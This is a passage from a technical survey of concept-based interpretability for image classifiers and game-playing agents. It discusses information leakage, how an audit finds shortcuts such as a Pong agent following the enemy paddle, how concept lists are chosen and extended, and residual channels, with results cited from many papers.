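An auditor can start by rounding the scores, training a new policy on the rounded values with the extractor fixed, and comparing it with the original policy. Rounding the original policy's inputs is quicker but less fair, since that policy could fail because it may never have received an exact 0 or 1 in training. If the new policy does worse, the scores probably contained useful information beyond what their names describe. If it does equally well in ordinary play, the original policy may still have used a redundant leaked cue, so the auditor should also compare the two policies in the changed games.

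A drop after rounding can also mean that the old policy made sensible use of uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues constructed data in which the concept is impossible to determine for one of the two labels. A model with rounded concepts scored 51.9%, barely better than guessing. They then used a technique based on Monte Carlo dropout, in which they switched off random parts of the extractor, rounded its answer, repeated this many times and averaged the answers. The average reflects how unsure the extractor is, and using it raised accuracy to 95.2%. In their version of the digit experiment, accuracy with the same technique stayed at 50.2%, so the technique had not brought back the leak.

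Lockhart and colleagues therefore regard these averages as free of leakage. Under Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, though, they leak in the first case, because they help predict the label when the true concept doesn't. An auditor looking for shortcuts has reason to prefer this stricter definition. For example, if the extractor becomes unsure whenever the enemy's paddle covers the ball, its uncertainty indicates where the enemy is.

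Ragkousis and Parbhoo grow a decision tree in two stages to find which decisions leakage affects. They first fit a tree to the true yes-or-no concepts, with a minimum number of examples in each leaf. They then try to extend each leaf using the soft scores of the concepts already tested on the path to it. The minimum leaf size stays the same, so a new split can't result merely from allowing smaller groups. Any new split on a score shows where the score contains information beyond the concept's yes-or-no answer.

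The size of the leak at a split is its information gain, the uncertainty about the label before the split minus the average uncertainty after it. In one experiment, the models had to tell the digits 6, 8 and 9 apart, and the first tree had 15 paths. With a separately trained extractor, the second stage extended three of them. On the most affected path, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, and the information gain was 0.230 bits. With a jointly trained extractor, the second stage extended six paths. Accuracy on that path reached 80.7%, and the information gain was 0.968 bits.

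The method also works for agents if the tree predicts actions instead of labels. Suppose 1,000 frames reach a leaf where the true answer to "ball above player" is yes, and the agent moves up in 500 of them. A split at 0.8 produces two groups of 500, with upward moves in 450 frames of one group and 50 of the other. This reduces uncertainty about the action from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. The auditor can then look at what else differs between the groups. If the enemy is high in nearly all the frames of one group and low in nearly all the frames of the other, the next step is to move the enemy and see whether the action changes. It is best to compute the gain on frames not used to fit the tree, because searching many thresholds will find small gains by chance.

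The thresholds are worth checking because a split at 0.5 tests whether the concept is true, while a split at 0.8 tests how confident the extractor is. A split on confidence may or may not have a sensible explanation. In one of Ragkousis and Parbhoo's examples, the tree separates two woodpecker species by whether the bird is at least 70% likely to have a solid breast pattern. This is plausible because the extractor was trained separately and the researchers had adjusted its scores to behave like probabilities. Jointly trained scores don't have this meaning, so a threshold of 0.8 on one of them can stand for almost anything.

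The method needs the true concept values. For Atari games, the auditor can often get these from the console's memory, even if the agent sees only pixels.

### Is leakage always bad?

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is a defect to remove. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual design lacks a necessary constraint. It requires the internal value for each concept to be good enough to predict that concept, but allows the value to encode anything else as well, even the whole image.

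They add a penalty for anything in the value that the true concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value towards 3 for every yes and −3 for every no. In the invented Pong extractor, this would push the scores of 0.9 and 0.7 together.

To test this, they chose features that were not on the concept list and measured how much the concept values reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the true concepts did. In two of their datasets, the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that describe other properties of the scene. The other two datasets in the table are CIFAR-10, which contains everyday photographs, and CUB, which contains pictures of birds.

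| Dataset | Uncertainty removed: usual design | Uncertainty removed: strongest penalty | Task accuracy: usual design | Task accuracy: strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

In the first two datasets, the listed concepts are almost useless for identifying the shape, yet the usual design identified it nearly every time. Most of its accuracy must have come from information that the concepts' names don't cover. Almudévar and colleagues say that the penalty shouldn't be faulted for lowering accuracy, since the drop reflects less reliance on unlisted information. Their penalty works much less well on photographs, where its strongest setting removed very little of the leakage. They acknowledge that leakage is still difficult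 to remove completely from varied data.

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. He calls leakage benign if the model's internal values preserve the information about the label that the true concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in the part of those values that changes when a person corrects that concept. To encourage benign leakage, he trains models to perform well when all the predicted concepts are replaced with true ones.

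He tested a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and a large residual channel of 500 unnamed values. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Of the five inputs with the greatest weight for each species, the two models shared 4.31 on average, while two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.45. On this evidence, he sees no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable.

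This is a reasonable defence of leaky models as classifiers that people can correct, but it is much less reassuring for someone looking for shortcuts. The two models may give the greatest weight to the same concepts, but the leaky one gains 26 percentage points from unnamed information, which could include a shortcut. For someone reading the displayed rules, shortcuts are the main reason to care about leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga considers concerns about shortcuts legitimate, but he sets them aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general.

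He also argues that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. Such a model can't explain why the correct label is correct, but its own decision depends only on the listed concepts, and a reader can find out how. An agent that plays badly because its list is too short can therefore still have rules that fully explain its actions.

Correcting a leaky concept can also change the hidden information it carries. In the invented Pong extractor, a score of 0.7 means that the ball is above the player and the enemy is low. Suppose a person confirms that the ball is above the player and sets the score to 1. The score is now above 0.8, so the tree takes the branch it learned for a high enemy, even though the correction was accurate and the enemy is still low.

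Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, have since examined such failures in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when one of Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions holds exactly and the other is arbitrarily close to holding. This is because the decision-maker may have learned to combine the concept with the leaked information, including the concept's usual errors, and a correction changes only one of the two.

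Verghese and colleagues also trained bird classifiers on 80 lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model was at some point worse than it had been without corrections. They added a penalty for corrections that make the model worse, which reduced this to 51.4% and made the remaining harm much smaller. They suggest that the harmful corrections are connected to shortcut learning, because the model relies on a combination of concepts common in training and does worse when someone changes part of it, but they didn't test this by looking for particular shortcuts.

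Almudévar and colleagues have the more relevant argument for finding shortcuts, even though their remedy is incomplete. Their argument is strongest in games like Pong, where the list of concepts covers what good play requires and a policy can play well without leaked information. If a game's list is too short, removing leakage may lower the score substantially. A designer could reasonably keep the leaky agent because it plays better, but its displayed rules would then have the same weakness as a surrogate's.

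## Choosing the list before the shortcut is known

Someone has to write the concept list before anyone can read the policy, when nobody knows yet which shortcut the agent will learn. This invites the objection that the audit is circular:

1. The displayed rules mention only concepts on the list.
2. People put a feature on the list only if they judge it relevant.
3. Reading the rules reveals a shortcut only if the rules mention its cue.
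4. So reading the rules reveals shortcuts only among features that people already judged relevant.

The conclusion follows, but how seriously it undermines an audit depends on what "relevant" means. If it means "likely to serve as a shortcut", an audit can only confirm existing suspicions and is hardly worth doing. The conclusion matters little if "relevant" just means "part of the game".

### What the Pong designers had to know

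In Pong, "relevant" had the harmless meaning. The enemy's paddle and its distance from the agent's paddle were on the list because they belong to SCoBots' general stock of objects and relations. Delfosse and colleagues only needed to know that the enemy's paddle existed to list it. They can't have listed it because they suspected the shortcut they later found, since they call that shortcut previously unknown.

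A general scheme like "every object, and every distance between two objects" can cover far more features than anyone has considered individually. A game with 3 objects has 3 pairs, but one with 20 has 190. *CDE* describes an even more general scheme, which uses as concepts the outlines of whatever objects a segmentation program finds in the picture, so the same method works in different environments.

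The objection still applies to the choice of scheme. Sonic's score display and the clouds behind him are useful to an agent, but a list of objects that the player can interact with would include neither. Pong was also an easy case because it has only three moving objects, so a list is unlikely to omit one. The Pong case shows that an audit can find a shortcut nobody suspected, but not how often this happens.

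### Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds

Image classifiers provide better evidence, because researchers can plant a cue and check whether an explanation reveals it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests three planted cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one task, a network estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and every training image of a child before puberty carried the hospital tag.

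To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if it then assigned more than 85% of these pictures to the cue's class, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10% of them for every cue and class.

One of the explanation methods they tested, TCAV, measures how strongly a network's prediction depends on concepts that the user defines. When the tag or the stripes were among these concepts, TCAV distinguished the reliant network from the normal one. It missed the blur even when the blur was on the list. When the researchers compared only the scores for ordinary medical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between the networks. The tag, once off the list, left no detectable trace in the concepts that remained. (A test on a short list of concepts can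 easily miss a small difference, so there may have been a faint one.)

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of the participants knew about the possible cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
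|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the reliant network, and that only TCAV led informed ones to do so. This slightly understates the effect of the pixel maps and TCAV on uninformed participants. Those who saw either one gave the reliant network a median rating of 3, one point below the normal network, while those who saw no explanation rated both networks at 4. But a median of 3 suggests only vague doubt, and it wouldn't tell anyone what to fix.

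These results apply more to surrogates than to policies trained on concepts, because TCAV describes a network that takes the whole image as input. They support the objection's claim that the cue must be on the list, and suggest that a reader is more likely to find a shortcut when warned. Delfosse and colleagues had no warning, but they were reading a rule rather than a score.

Other researchers are more optimistic about explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a method that looks for sounds recurring in the explanations of many recordings, instead of starting from a list of suspected cues. The researchers planted five cues, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly described three of these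 and raised no false alarms. It described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. An auditor could use that description but would have to listen to the recordings to identify the sound.

### What experts remove

The objection is stronger when an expert shortens the list. Delfosse and colleagues let experts remove objects, properties, relations between particular pairs of objects, and actions, for sensible reasons. Colour is useless for playing Pong but distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones in Ms. Pac-Man, so no single short list suits every game. Irrelevant concepts can also lead an agent to focus on noise, and they make its tree harder to inspect.

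Good play doesn't require shortcuts either, so an expert who removes everything a good player doesn't need will also remove many potential shortcut cues. As with the enemy's paddle, the new policy may be safer, but its rules can't show that an agent would tend to rely on the cue if it were available.

The guided SCoBots, for example, don't use colour in any of the nine games, and a human player of Breakout would hardly need it. But the pixel agents' scores collapsed when Blüml and colleagues coloured Breakout's paddle and ball red. If a surrogate had been restricted to the guided agents' concepts, its rules could not have included colour, and they would have suggested that the pixel agents responded only to positions and movement.

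The decision trees that led Delfosse and colleagues to the problems in Pong and Kangaroo both came from unguided agents, which had the full list of concepts. The tree they print for Skiing came from a guided agent, and its rule looks sensible. Three trees don't prove much, but they suggest that it is better to train an agent with the full list and read its tree before removing any concepts. An expert should also record what was removed and why, because a feature removed as irrelevant is a good candidate for a test on the pixel agents.

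### What a longer list costs

We could try to answer the objection by listing every concept. One drawback is the training time, shown here in hours and minutes for the agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained.

| Game | SCoBots, shortened list | SCoBots, full list | Pixel agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 7:26 | 7:32 | 11:20 |
| Pong | 5:42 | 7:41 | 10:55 |
| Kangaroo | 6:01 | 21:21 | 10:43 |
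| Seaquest | 8:53 | 25:12 | 10:51 |
| Average of nine games | 7:35 | 12:27 | 10:47 |

Using the full list barely lengthens training in Boxing, which has few objects, but makes it more than three times as long in Kangaroo, which has many. Part of the slowdown comes from the program computing the concepts one after another on a single processor, and Delfosse and colleagues say it could be made much faster. Even without a speedup, an extra 15 hours of computing is acceptable for a one-time audit.

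Using the full list doesn't always lower the score either. In Asterix, Freeway and Pong, the guided and unguided agents scored about the same. In Seaquest, the unguided agents scored 1,055 points, less than half as many as the guided agents but still more than the pixel agents.

The extra work for the reader is harder to reduce through engineering. Raman and colleagues use 228 concepts for Pong alone. They create these yes-or-no concepts by setting thresholds on a much smaller set of numbers, such as the heights and velocities of the ball and both paddles. A tree can therefore test the same quantity in many slightly different ways, and a reader has to work out which differences matter.

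A longer list also makes it more likely that the tree will use an irrelevant concept. Suppose ten states reach a node deep in a tree, and the agent moves up in five of them and down in the other five. A concept with random yes-or-no values separates the two groups perfectly with probability 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. The chance that at least one concept does so is 2.3% with 12 such concepts and 36% with 228. The concepts for Pong overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but some irrelevant features are still likely in the lower branches. Fitting the tree again on new data would remove most of them, because an accidental match is unlikely to recur.

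Very long lists can even defeat the purpose of the bottleneck. Debole and colleagues suspect that a large enough list of concepts preserves information about the answer even if the concepts are meaningless, as in the experiment where random boundaries helped a network tell odd digits from even ones. The extreme case so far is the language model Steerling. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that it has over a hundred thousand concepts and that the goal is to reach millions. Nobody could read through all the rules that use so many concepts. A person could search the list for a particular concept, but they would have to know what to look for, and the long list was supposed to remove that need.

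Even a list meant to include everything leaves things out. The 228 concepts include the opponent's height and velocity, so a reader could notice that a policy uses the opponent. But all of them describe the ball and the paddles over one or two frames, so the list omits the score, the colours and anything that takes three frames to show up. Raman and colleagues give two distances as examples, one between the agent's paddle and the ball and the other between the opponent and the ball. They don't mention the distance between the two paddles, which exposed the shortcut for Delfosse and colleagues.

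### Selecting concepts by their effect on decisions

An algorithm, rather than a person, can shorten a long list of concepts. Raman and colleagues call a concept decision-relevant if an agent without it would confuse states that require different actions. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), picks at most k concepts from a bank of K yes-or-no concepts.

DRS needs a trained reference policy π and its action values Qπ(s, a). These are expected total rewards like the ones VIPER uses, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ, the discount, a number slightly below 1. The distance between two states is the largest difference between their action values:

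D(s, s′) = max |Qπ(s, a) − Qπ(s′, a)|, with the maximum taken over all actions a.

Suppose moving up is worth 0.9 and moving down 0.2 in one state, while in another they are worth 0.4 and 0.8. The values differ by 0.5 for moving up and 0.6 for moving down, so D, the larger difference, is 0.6. If the chosen concepts have the same values in both states, the new policy has to treat the states alike. The abstraction error ε of a list is the largest D among all pairs of states that the list does not distinguish, so here ε is at least 0.6.

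A small ε limits how much worse the best policy on the list can be than the best policy overall:

loss of value ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

This guarantee is very weak in practice. With the discount of 0.99 that SCoBots use, 2/(1 − γ)² is 20,000, so an ε of only 0.01 allows a loss of 200 points, while the scores of two Pong policies can differ by at most 42. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one point requires an ε of 0.00005. The bound is informative mainly when ε is zero, because using the list then loses no points.

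To choose the concepts, DRS samples states from games played by the reference policy and considers every pair of them. It then searches for the list of at most k concepts that minimizes the total distance over the pairs the list fails to separate. The list must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the reference policy takes different actions, but DRS relaxes this requirement if no list can meet it.

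Raman and colleagues prove that a slightly different version of DRS finds the list with the smallest possible ε. That version has no 75% requirement and must separate pairs with larger distances before pairs with smaller ones. The researchers dropped this ordering in their experiments because it made the resulting policies worse.

They tested DRS in five environments, letting it choose a quarter of the available concepts in each, and compared it with three simpler methods. The first picked concepts at random, the second picked those that split the states most evenly, and the third picked those that best accounted for differences in the action values.

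| Environment | Task | DRS with error-free concepts, compared with the best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 159% better |
| Glucose | choose insulin doses for a simulated patient | 44% better |
| MiniGrid | find a key and open a door | 28% better |
| Boxing | Atari game | 5% better |
| Pong | Atari game | not the best |

DRS performed poorly in Pong when the concept values were free of errors, but did best there when a neural network estimated them from the screen. Raman and colleagues think the chosen concepts made better use of uncertainty. Leakage could also explain the result, because the network passed on its scores without rounding them. Retraining the policy on rounded scores would help decide between the two explanations.

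Raman and colleagues also report which kinds of concepts DRS picked for MiniGrid. On average, the 11 it chose from 44 included 3 of the 4 about the direction the agent faces, 3 of the 10 about the agent's position, and 1 of the 2 about whether the door is open. They included one concept about the key's vertical position and one about the door's, but none about the horizontal position of either. If the key always lay in the same column during training, this omission wouldn't hurt the agent's performance there. But if someone moved the key to another column, the agent would have no direct way to tell, much like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. The researchers don't test for this.

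### What selection can do to a shortcut

Raman and colleagues report no such breakdown for Pong, so we don't know whether the opponent's paddle remained after the selection. The following is an inference from their method about what could happen, not something they studied.

Suppose that in 100 invented Pong states, the ball is above the player in 50 and below in the other 50, and the enemy is on the same side as the ball in 49 of each 50. If the action values depend only on which side of the player the ball is on, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of states to separate. The concept "ball above player" separates all of them, and "enemy above player" separates 49 × 49 + 1 × 1 = 2,402, or 96%. Once "ball above player" is on the list, adding "enemy above player" separates no more pairs, so by DRS's criterion there is no benefit in giving it one of the k places.

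But the action values come from the reference policy. If this policy follows the enemy, its future rewards depend on where the enemy is, and the values could depend more on the enemy than on the ball. The same calculation would then favour keeping the enemy concept and dropping the ball concept. If the two concepts had the same value in every sampled state, DRS would have no basis for choosing between them.

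| Concepts kept | Policy trained on them | What its rules can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ball only | can't follow the enemy | nothing about a shortcut in the reference policy |
| Enemy only | can't follow the ball | dependence on the enemy, but not whether the agent would have preferred the ball |
| Both | may follow either | the shortcut, if the policy uses it |

DRS selects concepts for their reward in the training environment, where a shortcut works well. When two concepts are interchangeable, it is therefore better to keep both for an audit, even though one looks redundant. An auditor who receives a selected list should ask for the original concept bank and check which rejected concepts closely track the accepted ones.

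The selection could also help identify possible shortcuts. If DRS keeps a concept that an expert would have removed, either the expert has misjudged the game or the reference policy depends on something it shouldn't. But DRS can only choose among the concepts in the bank, so this doesn't help with a cue that nobody put there.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can write the list of concepts. In image classification, researchers usually ask it which concepts are useful for recognising a class, then filter out poor answers. Debole and colleagues compare lists for a standard collection of bird pictures. People chose 112 concepts, while three methods that use language models produced lists of 370, 723 and at least 2,000.

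The longer lists include some strange entries. Even after filtering, the concepts for recognising birds in photographs included "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a loud, melodious song". A photograph can't record a song, so a score for this concept must reflect something else in the picture. Debole and colleagues note that such concepts can still affect the model's decisions.

Asking a language model which features are useful also repeats the expert's mistake of judging relevance by what good performance requires. For Pong, a model would presumably name the ball and both paddles. It would be much less likely to name the score display, because that doesn't help anyone return the ball.

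A concept has to be detected as well as named. When Debole and colleagues compared the labels from three vision-language models with the correct ones, the best model for bird pictures had an average precision of 97%. On simple computer-generated scenes, no model exceeded 32%, perhaps because such pictures were rare in the models' training data. Atari screens might cause similar problems, and a rule that mentions "enemy" could then be based on something other than the enemy.

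Language models can also help define concepts. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) points out that "left of" means different things in different Atari games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform as the ladder, while Skiing depends on the skier's position relative to the midpoint between two flags. GRAIL's agents start from a language model's general definition of "left of" and adjust it during training, partly to earn more reward.

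This saves the designer from writing a separate formula for every game, and in simplified versions of three games the agents did at least as well as agents with handmade definitions. But a definition that changes to earn more reward can also come to include a shortcut while keeping its name. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that if the pull towards the original definition is too weak, the learned definition can become meaningless. Their agents also combine the readable rules with a neural network that works from pixels, so the rules don't cover everything that affects the agent's moves.

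A more promising approach is to ask for features that shouldn't matter. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows a language model examples from a text-classification task, without the correct answers, and asks for surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. The model has to write each pattern as a small program that returns true or false, so that it can be run on the whole data set.

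One of their tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but this doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, the researchers first check that the pattern's correlation with an answer also holds in a separate part of the data. They then have a language model edit the pattern out of the text while preserving the relationship between the sentences. If the classifier's confidence in the associated answer drops significantly, they conclude that it was using the pattern.

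The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical checks, and RoBERTa relied on six, so the same list of suspected patterns can give different results for different models. In a sentiment task, the method found no pattern that the classifier relied on.

Ravuru and Srivastava answer part of the circularity objection, since no person has to suspect a particular cue or even judge it relevant. But their main findings included biases towards negation and towards words shared by both sentences, which researchers had already described. The language model's training data may have included those descriptions, so finding these biases again is weak evidence that the model would find one nobody had described.

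An auditor could ask a language model the same question about a game, though Ravuru and Srivastava tested only text. The answer would probably include scoreboards, clouds and colours. It might well omit the enemy's paddle in Pong, because a good player has a reason to look at it. Asking which features are useful would add the paddle but miss the scoreboard, so an auditor should ask both questions and combine the answers. Even the combined list would be limited to what the language model can describe and the extractor can detect.

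## Finding out that the list is incomplete and extending it

Any list of concepts written in advance may be incomplete, so designers also need ways to find gaps after training. The simplest is to compare scores, which can reveal that a feature needed for good play is missing, but usually not that a shortcut cue is missing, because good play doesn't require one.

### What a low score reveals

If a policy trained on concepts scores well below a pixel agent in the same game, its concept list may lack something the game requires. In Boxing, the guided SCoBots scored well below the pixel agents, while SCoBots with the full list scored above them. Someone who saw only the first comparison could have guessed that the expert had removed too much, but perhaps not whether a concept or an action was missing.

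Too little training, a poor object extractor or the conversion into a decision tree can also lower the score. The designer can rule these out by training for longer, taking the concept values from the game's memory and testing the network that the tree imitates. If a large gap remains, an incomplete list is the most likely explanation.

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a more general measure, the completeness score:

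completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing).

A completeness score of 1 means the concepts are enough to match the model's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. In the paper's example, a model receives several independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be true, and answers yes if an odd number of them are true. Completeness is 1 when every feature is on the list but falls to 0 if even one is left off, because the missing feature can always reverse the answer.

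This makes it risky to extend a list one concept at a time. If two features are missing in this example, adding either one leaves completeness at 0, so a designer who tests them separately would reject both.

The drop to 0 also depends on the features being independent. We can apply the measure to a pixel agent by counting its own moves as the correct answers. In the invented Pong game used earlier, the agent follows the enemy's paddle, and a rule about the ball predicts 98% of its moves. A list with the ball but not the enemy has a completeness of (98 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.96. When the enemy is frozen, the rule predicts 50% of the moves, and completeness is 0. In both games the list lacks the one feature the agent follows, but the measure reveals this only when the enemy is frozen.

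Game scores have the same weakness. Removing the enemy from the list didn't lower SCoBots' score in Pong, so the shorter list was enough to play the game but not to describe the pixel agents. A designer who extends a list only until the score stops rising will often stop before adding the shortcut cue.

### Striking out candidates until none are left

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe a search that can signal a gap in the list directly. It starts when a person asks why an agent didn't follow a different plan. In their example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent plans to jump over a skull on its way to a key, and the person asks why it doesn't just walk left. Walking left fails because the skull is in the way. The search looks for a precondition, a concept that must be true for the action to work and that was false when it failed:

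1. List every concept that was false in the state where the action failed. These are the candidates.
2. Sample a nearby state by taking a random walk from a state in either plan, and try the same action there.
3. If the action works, strike out every candidate that is false in the sampled state, since the action evidently doesn't need it. If the action fails, strike out nothing.
4. Repeat until the sampling budget runs out, then give any remaining candidate as the explanation. If no candidates remain, report that the list is incomplete.

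Suppose the agent walks into the skull when three listed concepts are false: "no skull on the left", "holding the key" and "next to a ladder". The sampled states below are invented.

| Sampled state where walking left works | Candidates that are false there | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Upper platform, next to a ladder, no key | holding the key | no skull on the left, next to a ladder |
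| Bottom floor, skull far away, no key | holding the key, next to a ladder | no skull on the left |

The search would correctly find that walking left failed because there was a skull on the left. If the list had no concept for the skull, the same two samples would rule out the other two candidates, and the search would report a gap in the list.

A related search handles plans that work but have too high a cost. It looks for concepts that go with high-cost actions, trying larger and larger combinations, and reports a gap in the concept list if no combination explains the extra cost.

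For Montezuma's Revenge, Sreedharan and colleagues wrote ten concepts for each of two screens and added the negation of each. They tested the search on four failing plans, and it identified the right precondition every time. The right concept was on the list in all four cases, so these tests don't show how reliably the search detects when a concept is missing.

### When the wrong concept survives

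The search won't show that a concept is missing if a listed concept happens to be true in every sampled state where the action works. Suppose the list has no concept for the skull but includes "on an upper platform", and all the sampled states where walking left works are on upper platforms. The search would then produce the explanation that the agent can walk left only on an upper platform. One successful step left on the bottom floor would refute this, but the search may never sample one.

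A single exception rules out a candidate, whereas a fidelity score averages exceptions with everything else. If the wrong concept is false in 2% of the states where the action works, it has a 13% chance of remaining a candidate after 100 independent samples and a 0.004% chance after 500. But the search samples only near the two plans, where the wrong concept might have no exceptions.

This advantage largely disappears when a neural network or other classifier estimates the concepts, because an apparent exception could be a classification error. For this case, Sreedharan and colleagues give each candidate a probability, update it after every sample and reject the candidate only if its probability falls below 0.01. To simplify the calculation, they assume that a concept the action doesn't need is as common in states where the action works as in other states. A concept correlated with a missing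 precondition violates this assumption.

The effect can be large. Suppose the wrong concept is true in half of all sampled states but in 98% of those where the action works, and the classifier is right 99.7% of the time. Each time the concept appears to be true when the action works, the odds that it is a precondition roughly double (0.997/0.5). An apparent exception multiplies them by 0.006 (0.003/0.5). After 49 confirmations and one exception, the odds are about three trillion times higher than at the start. If the odds start out even, the calculation would rule out the concept only if the exception came first. Otherwise, it would give the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

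Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, warn of a similar mistake in systems that use listed concepts to interpret what a person wants. Such a system may settle on an explanation that uses only those concepts instead of recognising that it needs a new one. They suggest that the system should always remain somewhat uncertain about its explanation. In the example above, that would mean assigning some probability to the real cause not being on the list.

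The search also explains why an action fails in the game, while someone looking for shortcuts wants to know why an agent chose an action. An auditor could adapt the search by replacing "the action works" with "the agent chooses the action", though Sreedharan and colleagues don't test this. The auditor would start from a puzzling frame, such as one where the ball is above the agent but the agent moves down. If the search found no candidates, that would suggest the list is missing a concept. It could also mean that the agent moves up for two different reasons, neither of which is necessary, so the auditor would have to test combinations of concepts before drawing a conclusion.

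### Asking people for more concepts

People may be able to fill a gap in the list once they know about it. For two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, Sreedharan and colleagues asked graduate students to play and describe the concepts they thought relevant to particular actions. Six students produced 25 concepts for one version, and seven produced 38 for the other. The researchers kept the 18 and 32 concepts, respectively, that appeared most often in game states. Keeping only the most frequent concepts is a sensible way to save work, but it could discard one that matters only in rare situations.

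Kambhampati and colleagues suggest helping people by highlighting the parts of the screen that matter to the agent. Importance maps didn't show how the Pong agents used the enemy's paddle, but if a map highlights the paddle, that is a good reason to add it to the list of concepts.

### Unnamed inputs as a gauge

A designer can also measure how much a list lacks by adding a residual channel and seeing how much the results improve. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) does this with a channel of 20 unnamed values, using both full and deliberately shortened lists for images of birds (CUB) and other animals (AwA2).

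| Data set and number of concepts | Hard concepts only | Concepts and residual | Linear classifier given true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 100% |
| Birds, 22 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 84.9% |
| Animals, 85 | 92.3% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Animals, 9 | 68.2% | 91.8% | 76.2% |

The residual adds at most about 2 percentage points with the full lists and more than 20 with the short ones, so it does contribute more when concepts are missing. But the gains don't all have the same cause. With nine animal concepts, the model with a residual does better than a linear classifier given the true concept values, so it must be using information the listed concepts don't capture. With 22 bird concepts, the true values would give 84.9%, far more than either model achieves. Much of that shortfall could come from errors in predicting the listed concepts from the pictures rather than from missing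 concepts.

A large improvement therefore justifies looking for missing concepts, but it doesn't show which ones are missing. Marcou and colleagues leave it to future work to study more closely what their residual values encode.

A small improvement can also be misleading, because a model may rely on its residual even if the list is sufficient. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* by replacing a picture's concept values or residual values with those from another picture. They also trained models with a penalty on mutual information, which discourages the residual from repeating what the concepts already contain. The everyday objects in the table come from CIFAR-100, where the concepts are 20 broad categories and the task is to choose among 100 narrower ones.

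| Task and model | Accuracy | With correct concepts | With concepts from another picture | With residual from another picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, no residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Objects, ordinary residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Objects, penalised residual | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds, no residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Birds, ordinary residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
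| Birds, penalised residual | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

For the objects, the residual raises accuracy from 11% to 60%. This correctly indicates that the concept list is incomplete, since each broad category contains five narrower ones. For the birds, the ordinary residual adds only 4 points, yet wrong concepts barely affect that model, while a wrong residual reduces its accuracy to 4%. The model relies mostly on the residual's unnamed values, even though the named concepts would have been nearly enough. The penalty restores much of the concepts' influence, but the model still depends on the residual.

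In Pong, a residual could reintroduce the shortcut after a designer had removed the enemy from the list of concepts. The score would hardly change, since the ball is enough for good play. Penalising overlap between the residual and the concepts might not prevent this. The residual could contain only the gap between the enemy's height and the ball's, which is small in ordinary play and may be nearly unrelated to the ball's height. The penalty would then have little effect, but the policy could recover the enemy's height exactly by adding the gap to the ball's height.

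Marcou and colleagues address a different problem with residuals, which is that correcting a concept normally leaves the residual unchanged. Their model learns how concepts and residual values vary together, so that correcting a concept also updates the related residual values. For one concept and one residual value, the update is

new residual = old residual + (covariance / variance of the concept) × change in the concept.

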